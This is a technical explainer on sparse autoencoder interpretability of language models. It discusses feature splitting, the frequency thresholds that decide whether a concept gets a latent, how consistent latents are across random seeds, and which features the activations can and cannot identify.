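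Splitting also explained why some latents in the smallest dictionaries fired on every occurrence of a single token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. These latents were puzzling because a model can learn what usually follows a token without using its MLP, so there is no obvious reason for it to use MLP capacity on this. Larger dictionaries contained many latents for "P" in different contexts, with different effects on the next token, and the single latent in the smaller dictionary was a rough average of them.

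### How to check a narrow latent

Reading only a latent's strongest examples can make it look more interpretable than it is. Bricken and colleagues therefore divided each latent's range, from zero to its maximum activation, into 11 equal intervals and read examples from all of them. One author scored 412 intervals for interpretability without knowing whether each came from a latent or a neuron. The median score was 12 out of 14 for latents and 0 for neurons. Strong activations fitted the proposed meanings better than weak activations did.

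Next, they compared some latents with a proxy, a formula that estimates from the text alone whether the context is present. The proxy is the logarithm of P(text given the context) / P(text). For base64, each of the 64 permitted characters has a probability of 1/64 in the numerator. If "zA" makes up one in a million tokens of ordinary training text, its ratio is (1/64)² / 0.000001, or about 244, so the logarithm is positive, which indicates base64. If "the" makes up 5% of tokens, its ratio is below 0.0001 and its logarithm is strongly negative.

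According to the proxy for Arabic script, 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic latent fired were Arabic. The figure was 25% where the latent was barely active and 98% where its activation was above 5. The latent also missed some Arabic, such as the prefix "al-" ("the"), but a second Arabic latent fired in exactly those places. The main base64 latent had a correlation of only 0.38 with its proxy. They attribute this mostly to the proxy, which also accepts hexadecimal strings, while the dictionary has a separate latent for those. They picked these cases because the contexts are easy to define. Nobody has a comparable proxy for "the" in field theory, so the evidence for such latents rests more on reading examples.

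The third check concerns the model's output. Multiplying a latent's direction by the model's output weights shows how much the latent raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. The autoencoder isn't trained on these weights, so it is informative if the favoured tokens fit the proposed meaning. The scores could still mislead if the latent's actual effect were negligible. To test this, the researchers subtracted the latent's contribution from the activation vector, ran the rest of the model and recorded which predictions got worse. Without the Arabic latent, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. They also fixed latents at high values and found that the generated text matched the latents' proposed meanings.

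Finally, they linked latents across dictionary sizes using masked cosine similarity. They compared two latents' activations only on the tokens where the first fires, then only on those where the second fires, and kept the higher similarity. To see why the mask is needed, suppose a broad latent fires on 1,000 tokens and a narrow one fires on 50 of these, both always at strength 1. Their ordinary cosine similarity is 50/√(1,000 × 50), or 0.22, which would suggest they are hardly related, but their similarity on the narrow latent's 50 tokens is 1.

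They drew a link wherever the result was above about 0.4, which kept the diagram readable. This threshold is lenient. If both latents fire at equal strength, their similarity on the narrow latent's tokens is the square root of the fraction of those tokens on which the broad latent also fires, so an overlap of 16% is enough. A link therefore shows that two latents are related, but not that one is a subset of the other.

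### "The" in mathematical prose

In the smallest dictionary, one latent fires most strongly on "the" in mathematical text. It also fires on words such as "special" and "this", which can likewise come before a noun in such text. We can therefore describe it either by what activates it or by what it predicts, namely a mathematical noun phrase. In the dictionary with 16,384 latents, Bricken and colleagues found versions of it for separate subfields:

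| Dictionary size | Where the latent fires | Examples of next words it favours |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | "the" in mathematical prose | denominator, remainder, theorem |
| 16,384 | "the" in machine learning | dataset, classifier |
| 16,384 | "the" in abstract algebra and topology | quotient, subgroup |
| 16,384 | "the" in gravitation and field theory | gauge, Lagrangian, spacetime |

The larger dictionaries also had separate latents for "the" and "a", which precede slightly different nouns. A latent in a larger dictionary could descend from several latents in a smaller one, so the links did not form a tree. For example, a latent for "the in physics" could have both a "the" latent and a physics latent as parents. Some narrow latents therefore arise by merging, which makes the word "splitting" a little misleading.

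In the largest dictionaries, some latents were even narrower. A series of them fired one after another on the words of a standard software licence disclaimer, "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE", as if the model had memorised it. A narrow condition can still be common, and this disclaimer appears at the top of many source files, so there were plenty of examples for learning these latents.

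### Three latents for base64

The smallest dictionary had one base64 latent, which seemed to fire on every token of base64 strings. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, which together covered roughly the same tokens. One fired more on letters and another fired more on digits. These two predicted nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gave much lower scores to digits. The model's tokenizer would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token cannot be followed by another digit. Separating letters from digits therefore improves next-token prediction, which is good evidence that the model itself makes this distinction.

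The third latent followed no obvious rule. The first clue was its strong response to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. Bricken and colleagues then decoded the strongest examples of all three latents. Base64 turns every three bytes into four characters, so the result depends on where decoding starts, and they chose the stretch that gave the most printable characters. This favours readable results, but equally for all three latents. The third latent's examples contained stretches that decoded to ASCII text (ordinary letters, digits and punctuation), while none of the strongest examples for the other two did.

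Probably no one would have thought to look for this distinction. Even someone who had found one of the latents could easily have missed it, because "base64 text" correctly labels all three. The researchers noticed that the label was incomplete only because a single base64 latent in the smaller dictionary had become three in the larger one, and they had to explain why.

### Whether the model has these features

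Narrow latents could come from the text, the dictionary method, or the model. To test the first possibility, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each of the model's weight matrices and trained a dictionary on the result. Many of the latents fired on a single token. The others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of broad contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could not interpret them. The text alone therefore does not account for latents like those for the three kinds of base64. The researchers also trained a second model from a different random start. The typical latent had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the second model's dictionary, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The latents are therefore reproducible, but they could still come from the dictionary method, because a method that favours conjunctions would probably produce the same ones both times.

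Researchers disagree about whether these context-specific latents are artifacts of the method. The sparsity penalty favours a single latent for "the" in physics text, even if the model represents "the" and physics separately. But the model may also have a feature for the combination, because such a feature allows sharper predictions.

The case for a joint feature is strongest when a word's chance of following "the" depends on the topic. Take "normal". In ordinary text, it is no more likely after "the" than after other words, but physics texts often mention "the normal force". The invented figures here are for how often "normal" comes next, per 10,000 words:

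| Previous word | Ordinary text | Physics text |
|---|---|---|
| Not "the" | 1 | 2 |
| "the" | 1 | 40 |

Adding a fixed amount to a word's score multiplies its probability by a roughly fixed factor. If "the" and the physics context contribute separately, physics doubles the probability of "normal" and "the" leaves it unchanged. The prediction for "the" in physics is then 2 per 10,000, a twentieth of the true figure. Strengthening the effect of "the" in every context would correct this, but the model would then predict "normal" far too often in recipes and news reports. A joint feature for "the" in physics can add the missing ln 20, or about 3 points of score, in that context alone.

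This argument supports some joint features, but not necessarily a hundred for "the". "Lagrangian" hardly ever occurs outside physics and mathematics, so the model can raise that word's score after every "the" while barely worsening its predictions in other text. The model could also keep separate features for "the" and physics and add a small correction when both are present. Either arrangement might appear in a sparse dictionary as a latent for "the in physics".

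The argument also depends on the model's depth. In a one-layer model, the MLP's activations affect the output scores almost linearly, so the model can't combine the two conditions later. In a deeper model, an early layer can pass on "the" and physics separately, and a later layer can combine them.

Finding only narrow latents is no evidence that a network lacks the broad category, because dictionary learning would split the category even if the network had it. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies". In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) give the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, although the model may rely on punctuation in general. In a more extreme example from *Feature Superposition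 in Neural Networks* (2026), a random dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower combined reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best possible dictionary of two.

A weaker sparsity penalty would not necessarily solve the problem. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes small networks trained on an artificial task that limits how many meaningful features there can be. With a penalty of 0.1 or more, the number of features the autoencoders found levelled off as the dictionaries grew, though a penalty of 10 suppressed the features altogether. With a penalty of 0.01, the number kept rising, so in this experiment too little sparsity pressure caused the spurious splitting. Natural text has far more contexts and no known limit on features, so this method can't be used to choose the right penalty for a language model.

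### Breaking latents into simpler ones

If a joint latent is only a combination of simpler parts, it should be possible to split it into those parts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tried this with dictionaries for GPT-2 small in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They first tested what a larger dictionary adds by inserting its latents one at a time into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the latent repeated information already in the smaller dictionary, and could instead replace one or more of the old latents.

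A larger dictionary finds features that the smaller one missed, but it also rearranges what the smaller one had already found. When the dictionary grew from 768 latents to 1,536, 657 of the larger dictionary's latents counted as new because no direction in the smaller dictionary closely resembled theirs. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". Inserting all the new latents into the smaller dictionary reduced the reconstruction error by almost 10%. Some of the other latents each resembled several in the smaller dictionary, as a latent for blue squares would resemble both a "blue" latent and a "square" latent. How much of a larger dictionary is new and how much is rearranged can't be inferred from its size.

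They then trained a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 latent directions of a larger dictionary. It had to rebuild each direction from a few of its 2,304 "meta-latents", about four on average. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The latent for Android broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. However, the four wrong answers were random latents, so a general idea of the topic would often have been enough to pick the right one.

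The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary small dictionary. When Leask and colleagues replaced them with their closest matches from such a dictionary and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction became only slightly worse. This is good evidence that narrow latents share parts with broad ones, but weaker evidence that they consist only of those parts. The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions. The rest may include what identifies Einstein, since the parts found for him, apart from the initial E, would fit other famous German physicists just as well.

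A real joint feature would also share parts with other features because of its effects on the output. Bricken and colleagues suggest that features with similar effects have similar directions. A feature for "the in physics" has to promote nouns, as other "the" features do, and physics vocabulary, as other physics features do. Its direction would then lie close to both groups, so a meta-SAE could partly rebuild it from them even if the model computed the pair as a unit.

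Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, based a training method on this diagnosis. A meta-SAE trains alongside the main autoencoder, whose loss includes an extra penalty for each direction that the meta-SAE can easily rebuild. In the published examples, the latents became more specific, although the penalty might have been expected to split conjunctions into separate latents, such as one for "the" and one for physics. An ordinary autoencoder for GPT-2 large had one latent for the word "too", while the new method produced separate latents for "too hot" and "me too". On the larger model Gemma 2 9B, the method separated edible cookies from browser cookies, and Adobe Flash from other flashes.

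Levinson calls a latent "atomic" if it has a single coherent meaning, whereas Leask and colleagues use the word for a latent that cannot be divided further. A latent for "cookies in a recipe" can be atomic in Levinson's sense and still combine a word with a context. The Adobe Flash latent shows why such latents are useful. The ordinary autoencoder's latent for "flash" had a label about sudden, brief events, with nothing to suggest the software. The Adobe Flash latent fires rarely compared with the general one, and it had the highest label score in the Gemma analysis.

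The overall improvement was small. On GPT-2 large, the average label score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the reconstruction error also rose by 9.3%. The tendency of latents to fire together was 7.5% lower than in the main comparison autoencoder, but only about 2% lower than in four other ordinary autoencoders. Splitting a latent also didn't always improve its label score. The single "too" latent scored 0.727, while its two replacements scored 0.681 and 0.174.

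### Evidence from what the model does

Comparing directions cannot show whether a model treats "the in physics" as a unit. A better test would measure its output with both parts present, with each part alone, and with neither. If g is the score of a possible next word, the interaction between the parts is:

g(both) − g("the" only) − g(physics only) + g(neither)

It is zero if the effects are additive. For "normal" in the invented figures, it is ln 40 − ln 1 − ln 2 + ln 1, which is again ln 20, or about 3.

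In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured interactions of this kind among existing latents. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents at one position, removed 384 random subsets of them in turn, and recorded how the model's behaviour changed. They fitted a separate effect for each latent to 256 of the subsets and used the sum of these effects to predict the other 128. Some variation remained unexplained in all 57 combinations of model, layer and task, but often not much. For subject-verb agreement in the model Mistral-7B, the unexplained share was about 2%. It rose to about 12% when they randomly rotated the latents' directions within the same subspace, so the learned directions are not arbitrary. Adding an effect for each pair of latents improved the predicted ranking of subsets in all 18 main settings.

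The effects of latents therefore mostly add up, with small exceptions. This makes it less likely that models need a joint feature for every combination, at least on these tasks. The evidence is weaker for rare conjunctions, because Ma and colleagues chose the most active latents on each prompt. If a dictionary has merged "the" and physics into one latent, the pair also cannot appear as an interaction between two latents.

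The test would have to use separate latents for "the" and physics. Even then, a positive result would need careful interpretation, because a later layer may combine two features that the layer under study stores separately. In a one-layer model, the interaction would be close to zero because the MLP's activations affect the scores almost linearly, so researchers could instead compare the joint latent's effect on each next word with the summed effects of a "the" latent and a physics latent. The word lists for the subfields of mathematics do not show whether the joint effect differs from the sum, since adding the separate effects of "the" and algebra would also favour "subgroup".

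*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compares dictionaries trained to preserve the model's output with ordinary ones trained only to rebuild activations. The ordinary dictionary had separate latents for phrases such as "led by", "stop by" and "Posted by", while the output-trained one had latents for "by" or "from" in a broad range of contexts. The same happened with "at". Distinguishing some narrow contexts seems to help rebuild activations more than it affects what the model does. But the output-trained dictionary wasn't broader everywhere. It had 48 latents in a group that mostly responds to the marker between documents, and the ordinary one had 2.

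The strongest evidence that the method causes much of the splitting comes from decomposing the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues compared small and large decompositions of the same model and counted how many units in the small one had more than one close match in the large one. When the large decomposition had eight times the capacity of the small one, 57.0% of transcoder latents had multiple matches, compared with 2.7% of the pieces found by their weight decomposition method. Stricter or looser definitions of a match changed the result little.

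Although the method resists splitting, its pieces were less consistent between training runs. When Bushnaq and colleagues changed only the random seed, the output directions of the pieces had an average similarity of 0.48 to their closest matches, against 0.81 for transcoders trained in the usual way. They suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, two decompositions could both describe the model correctly even though only one contains a piece for "the in physics".

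## How a concept's frequency decides whether it gets a latent

How often a concept occurs in text strongly affects whether a dictionary has a latent for it. Early large-scale evidence came from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on activation vectors from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. The three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In a sample of 10 million tokens, 2% of the latents in the smallest dictionary never fired, compared with 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest therefore had only about 12 million live latents.

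### The missing London boroughs

To check whether a concept had a latent, the researchers gave the model a phrase ending in the concept's name, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote a label for each latent, and a person judged whether any label singled out the concept. A label about mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman did not count, but one that said "especially" Feynman was just specific enough to count.

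Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. But Templeton and colleagues found latents in the largest dictionary for only about 60% of the boroughs, or roughly 19 out of 32. The true share may be somewhat higher, since the search could have missed a borough's latent if it ranked sixth or had a vague label.

A larger dictionary uses only some of its extra latents to fill such gaps. The smallest dictionary had one San Francisco latent, the middle one had two in its place, and the largest had eleven, although the largest apparently had none for about 13 London boroughs. The two larger dictionaries also had latents for new concepts, such as a group for earthquakes that had no counterpart in the smallest.

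A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. This matters especially for conjunctions, whose parts may already have latents. Other concepts may be in the part of the activation vector that the dictionary does not reconstruct, which in their study was up to 35% of the variance.

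### One over the number of live latents

The researchers then measured how common a concept has to be to get a latent. They chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables). Each concept was a single word with few other meanings, and the words varied widely in frequency. They estimated each word's frequency from text similar to the autoencoders' training data and checked whether each dictionary had a latent for it.

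Common elements almost always had a latent, while rare ones did not. Concepts had an even chance of having a latent at a similar frequency in all four categories. In every dictionary, this frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For 12 million live latents, that ratio is about 8 occurrences in 100 million tokens.

| Latents in the dictionary | Share dead | Live latents | One over the number of live latents |
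|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 97 in 100 million |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 37 in 100 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 8 in 100 million |

When the researchers multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. They speculate that this may reflect Zipf's law, a common pattern in which the nth most common item is about 1/n as frequent as the most common one. If dictionaries learned concepts in order of frequency, one with twelve times as many live latents would learn concepts twelve times rarer. This would explain why the threshold is inversely proportional to the number of live latents, but not why it is so close to one over that number.

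The threshold is approximate. The researchers counted a word only where it had a space on both sides, so they missed it before a comma or full stop, and they also counted the verb "lead" as the metal. These errors affect all three dictionaries in the same way, so the comparison across dictionary sizes is more reliable than the exact frequencies.

If the same rule held for conjunctions, even the smallest dictionary would probably have a latent for the invented example from the first section, the word "the" in a question about physics. That combination occurs 250 times in 100 million tokens. Adding a fourth condition that holds 1% of the time would reduce this to 2.5, and a dictionary would then need about 40 million live latents to have an even chance of including one for the new combination. If 65% of latents were again dead, it would need about 114 million in total.

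These estimates are probably optimistic. A dictionary can often reconstruct a conjunction fairly well from latents for its separate conditions, so adding a latent for the whole combination improves reconstruction less than adding one for a single word such as "hydrogen", which has no obvious parts. A conjunction may therefore have to be more common than a single word to get its own latent.

Rare concepts also need enough training data. Templeton and colleagues reason that if each latent needs a fixed number of examples, the data must grow in proportion to the number of latents. But when they found the settings that minimized loss for each compute budget, the best number of training steps grew somewhat more slowly than the best number of latents. Gao and colleagues' tests showed a similar pattern. Concepts near the frequency threshold for getting a latent therefore get fewer examples as dictionaries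 grow.

### The ultralow-density cluster

A latent can also fire rarely because its training failed. In the 4,096-latent dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, 168 latents were dead and another 292 were in the ultralow-density cluster, a group of rarely firing and mostly uninterpretable latents. Bricken and colleagues considered this cluster an artefact of training.

Interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's replication, published with their paper, cast doubt on this. Nearly all the latents in the cluster shared one encoder direction, and the same direction appeared when Nanda trained another autoencoder from a different random start. An accident of training would normally differ between runs, so Nanda suggested that the direction reflected something true about the model, but could not work out what it meant. When Nanda trained an autoencoder whose latents had to stay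 perpendicular to that direction, another cluster formed along a new one.

In February 2024, Anthropic published an informal note with a possible explanation for the shared direction. Some of the model's neurons are only weakly active on any text, so after the autoencoder subtracts the offset b, their values are almost the same on every token. Suppose 50 such neurons each have a value of about −0.1. An encoder weight of 1 on each lowers a latent's weighted sum by about 5 on every token, just as lowering the latent's constant by 5 would.

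If a latent has not found a useful direction, training reduces its activation whenever it fires. Training lowers the constant, increases the weights on these weakly active neurons, and shrinks the weights on all the others. Failed latents therefore end up with nearly the same encoder row. This shared direction recurs across random starts because the same neurons are weakly active each time.

On this account, the shared direction reflects a property of the model rather than anything in the text. The account also fits the random-looking decoder directions in the cluster, since these latents never learned a useful output. Anthropic concludes that the L1 penalty kills them before they learn a useful direction. The cluster as a whole is therefore less likely to consist of real rare features, although a few real features could have equally low densities.

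### What a density cut-off removes

The simplest way to discard failed latents is to set a minimum density. Barez and colleagues give the example of treating a latent as dead if it fires on fewer than 0.01% of tokens, and add that the threshold should depend on the setting. This cut-off is 100 tokens per million, 40 times the density of a perfect latent for "the" in a question about physics, so it would discard that latent. It would also discard many of the latents in Bricken and colleagues' interpretable group, whose most common density is around 10 tokens per million.

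In Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary, the 0.01% density cut-off would count at least 9 million of the 12 million live latents as dead. The average token activated fewer than 300 latents in each of their dictionaries, so the densities of all the latents in a dictionary add up to less than 300. At most 300/0.0001, or 3 million, of them can therefore have a density of 0.01% or more.

Templeton and colleagues themselves count a latent as dead if it doesn't fire in 10 million tokens. This test is much more lenient, but like Gao and colleagues' limit of the same length, it can count a working latent as dead. If a concept near the frequency threshold occurred independently, on average once in 12 million tokens, a latent that fired only on that concept would have a 43% chance of not firing in the sample. They would have needed 36 million tokens for a 95% chance of seeing it fire.

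The risk is probably lower in practice, because many latents also fire on related text. For example, latents for countries often fire on descriptions of a country as well as on its name. But some of the 65% of latents that the study counted as dead may have worked but fired rarely.

### Which latents recur with a different seed

If a concept is rare enough, chance may decide whether it gets a latent in a dictionary. Researchers can test this by changing the seed, the number that determines an autoencoder's random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents on an MLP in the small language model Pythia 160M. Both used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the seed differed.

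Each latent in one dictionary was paired with a latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones), once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of latents were shared. Across nine seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's latents were not shared with any of the other eight. Two dictionaries of 131,072 latents, trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared only 30%.

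Some of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to definite articles and similar words in legal and formal text, like "the in physics", and its label predicted well where it fired. Its partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.27 and responded to punctuation and short connecting words. Another responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its partner responded to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose picked these pairs for their contrast, so the pairs are not typical, but they show that a narrow latent learned in one run can be missing from another.

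Dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty shared more latents with each other than TopK dictionaries did. Longer training increased the overlap, while using more latents, or more active latents per token, reduced it. Training on more data may not be enough to make dictionaries agree. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that additional data brings diminishing gains, and that similar functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

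Frequency explains only part of the difference. The latents that fired most often recurred with all the other seeds, and the rarest recurred with none. But between these extremes, many unshared latents fired more often than the average latent that all nine dictionaries shared.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on GPT-2 with 96 seeds. For each latent in one dictionary, they calculated what share of the other dictionaries contained a match with a similarity of at least 0.7. The average was about 75%, but most latents recurred either in nearly every dictionary or in almost none. Those that recurred in at least 95% of dictionaries fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for those that recurred in at most 5%. The unstable latents often responded to word fragments or punctuation. Removing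 them damaged the reconstruction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many.

The individual unstable latents changed between dictionaries, but together they covered much the same region of activation space in each. For example, suppose one dictionary has the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). Both sets consist of perpendicular directions and cover the same three-dimensional space. But the highest similarity between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 0.67, so no latent would have a match at a threshold of 0.7.

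The second dictionary is slightly worse if the true features lie along the first set. Latent activations cannot be negative, so its best reconstruction of (1, 0, 0) uses two latents and leaves a squared error of 1/9. Training tends to correct this error when the feature is common. But a feature that occurs on only a few tokens per million has a tiny effect on the average loss, so the starting weights may determine which set the autoencoder learns. A second dictionary could therefore contain nearly the same information about "the" in physics and other sciences without a latent that fits the label "the in physics".

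A researcher who needs a particular unstable latent would have to train many dictionaries. If the latent has a 5% chance of appearing in each one, it takes 14 to have an even chance of finding it. Gerasimov and colleagues also combined latents from many seeds into new dictionaries. When they kept the latents most likely to recur and trained the new dictionary briefly, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one. Selecting latents this way makes the dictionary more reproducible, but it would also remove a real narrow latent that few seeds find.

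Even the unstable latents in this study were not especially rare. Their density of 0.18% is 1,800 tokens per million, about 700 times that of the invented three-part conjunction. The averages therefore provide little direct evidence about features that occur only a few times per million tokens.

### Which latents persist in larger dictionaries

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) found more stability when they compared dictionaries of different sizes. For each of two embedding models, which convert a whole text into a single vector, they trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents. They counted a direction as persistent if every larger dictionary contained a match with a similarity of at least 0.7. In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of directions were persistent for Google's Gemini embedding model and 69.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron model.

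More common latents were more likely to persist, which fits a theorem in the same paper about the order in which dictionaries recover features. In dictionaries with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80% to 92% of the time. The link was weaker in the smallest dictionaries.

This persistence also depends on how many latents may be active at once. When Peng and colleagues raised this number from 32 to 128 in the 4,096-latent Gemini dictionary, the share of persistent directions fell from 72.6% to 58.7%. Some small dictionaries contain latents that combine several concepts. One latent in the 4,096-latent Gemini dictionary responded to the word "transform", electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The largest dictionary had separate latents for these three concepts.

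Persistence of about 70% may seem to contradict Paulo and Belrose's finding that only 30% of latents recur with a different seed. But the first figure describes a small dictionary, whose latents mostly represent common features, and the second describes a much larger one. Peng and colleagues' own test with different seeds shows the same decline with size. These are their results for the Gemini model:

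| Latents in the dictionary | Matched in a same-sized dictionary with another seed | Matched in every larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (91.8%) | 303 (59.2%) |
| 4,096 | 3,564 (87.0%) | 2,974 (72.6%) |
| 32,768 | 17,856 (54.5%) | 15,881 (48.5%) |

As the dictionaries grow, the number of latents that recur across seeds rises, but more slowly than the total. The 2,974 persistent directions in the 4,096-latent dictionary would make up only 2.3% of a dictionary with 131,072 latents, so they could all recur reliably even if most of the other latents changed with the seed. If 30% of the larger dictionary's latents recurred, that would be about 39,000, far more than the smaller dictionary contains.

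The percentages are not directly comparable because Peng and colleagues studied vectors for whole texts and matched only decoder directions, while Paulo and Belrose studied vectors for single tokens and required the encoder directions to match too. But both sets of results suggest that common features appear consistently across dictionaries, while many of the additional latents in larger dictionaries depend on chance.

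Peng and colleagues also trained dictionaries on different sets of texts while keeping the embedding model the same. Between 26% and 59% of directions in dictionaries of 16,384 latents had a match in the other dictionary, depending on which two sets they compared. Features common in both sets were more likely to match. Some of the mismatch probably comes from random variation in training, but the link with frequency suggests that the dictionary's own data matter. Templeton and colleagues could not establish this because their autoencoders' training data closely resembled Claude's.

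A researcher may therefore be able to make a rare conjunction easier to find by training the dictionary on text that contains it more often. If physics made up 5% of the dictionary's training data instead of 0.5%, "the" in a question about physics would occur 25 times per million tokens instead of 2.5, giving the autoencoder ten times as many examples to learn from. This would help reveal a conjunction feature only if the language model already had one.

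## What the mathematics says can and cannot be recovered

In the two-dimensional example, the L1 penalty is 1.41 with a joint latent for "the in physics" and 2 with separate latents, so it favours the joint latent. But each joint latent takes a place in the dictionary that another feature could have had. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, argued that a common pair of features could therefore keep a rarer feature out of the dictionary.

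### A common pair against a rare feature

A small calculation shows when this happens. Suppose a model has three atomic features with perpendicular directions: "the", physics and chess notation. Two of the dictionary's three latents already capture "the" and physics. The third could capture either chess notation or "the in physics". Assume that every feature has strength 1 when present, that chess notation never shares a token with the other two, and that training finds the activations with the lowest loss.

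With the usual shrinkage to s − λ/2, a latent that represents a strength s on its own has a loss of λ²/4 + λ(s − λ/2), or λs − λ²/4. With λ at 0.1, the losses per token are:

- chess with its own latent: 0.1 × 1 − 0.0025 = 0.0975
- chess without a latent: 1² = 1
- "the" and physics with separate latents: 2 × 0.0975 = 0.195
- "the" and physics with a joint latent: 0.1 × 1.414 − 0.0025 = 0.139

The chess latent lowers the loss by 0.9025 on every chess token, and the joint latent lowers it by 0.056 on every token where the pair occurs. The ratio is 16.1, so the joint latent reduces total loss more if the pair is more than about 16 times as common as chess. In the invented figures from the first section, "the" occurs in physics text 250 times per million tokens, so a joint latent for that pair would displace any feature that occurs fewer than about 15 times per million.

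The ratio falls from 170 when λ is 0.01 to 2.4 when λ is 0.5, so a weak penalty protects rare features. But a weak penalty also lets the autoencoder use many latents at once, and Till doubts that any value in between avoids both problems. If the penalty is instead 0.1 for each active latent, as JumpReLU allows, merging lowers the loss by 0.1 and the chess latent lowers it by 0.9, so the ratio is only 9.

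Till argues that adding a fourth latent may not solve the problem, because the strengths of "the" and physics may vary, and the extra latent could then go to another mixture of the two. For example, suppose the pair often occurs with strengths 1 and 0.5. The existing latents can already represent this, but a latent pointing exactly along (1, 0.5) would lower the loss by another 0.0085 per token. This mixture would have to be about 106 times as common as chess for the fourth latent to represent it instead of chess, which is quite possible for a word like "the". *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) later showed that joint latents do appear when the true features are known.

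The same arithmetic also disfavors rare conjunctions. If its parts already have latents, a two-part conjunction must be 16 times as common as an atomic feature to be worth adding to the dictionary. For three parts the factor is 7.4, because merging three latents saves more. Multiplying the thresholds that Templeton and colleagues measured for single words by 7.4 gives about 720, 270 and 60 occurrences in 100 million tokens for their three dictionaries. "The" in a question about physics occurs 250 times, so the smallest dictionary would probably lack a latent for it, the middle one would be borderline, and the largest would probably have one. These figures assume a penalty of 0.1, which is only an example.

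### Features that activations cannot separate

So far, the true features have been taken as known. But a researcher has only the activations, and two different sets of features may explain them equally well. Features are identifiable if only one set is consistent with both the activations and the stated assumptions.

Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, give a minimal example in which an activation takes only two values, u and v, equally often. One explanation has two concepts, each present half the time and each always producing its own value. In the other, concept a is present three quarters of the time and produces u two thirds of the time and v otherwise, while concept b is present the rest of the time and always produces v. Both explanations predict the same activations, so more data would not help to choose between them. Yet when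 the value is v, the concept is certain under the first explanation, while a and b are equally likely under the second.

Features that always occur together cause the same difficulty. If one feature has direction (1, 0), another has (0, 1), and both always have strength 1, every activation vector is (1, 1). A single feature along the diagonal could produce the same vectors. If the strengths vary independently, the vectors spread over part of a plane, which rules out a single feature but still permits many pairs of directions.

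Rare features are more exposed to this, because two features may never appear apart in the data. Suppose a feature has 20 training examples and a second feature accompanies it 95% of the time. If the examples are independent, there is a 36% chance that the second feature is present in all 20. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) therefore includes among its conditions for identifying features that they rarely occur together, that each input contains a limited number of them, and that their directions do not overlap much. Its theorem applies even when the number of features is unknown, but it identifies the minimal set.

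A milder problem arises when one feature implies another. Quantum mechanics is a part of physics, so a "quantum" feature is active only when the physics feature is. Let a be the parent's direction and f its strength, and let b be the child's direction and g its strength. Peng and colleagues point out that for any number t of zero or more:

fa + gb = (f + tg)a + g(b − ta)

The right-hand side is another pair of features, with a stronger parent and a child that points in a different direction. For example, let both strengths be 1, with a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and t = 0.5. The parent then contributes (1.5, 0) and the child (−0.5, 1), which still sum to (1, 1), so the activations do not determine the child's direction. But the parent and the child are active on the same inputs in every version, so a researcher can still learn when each feature occurs.

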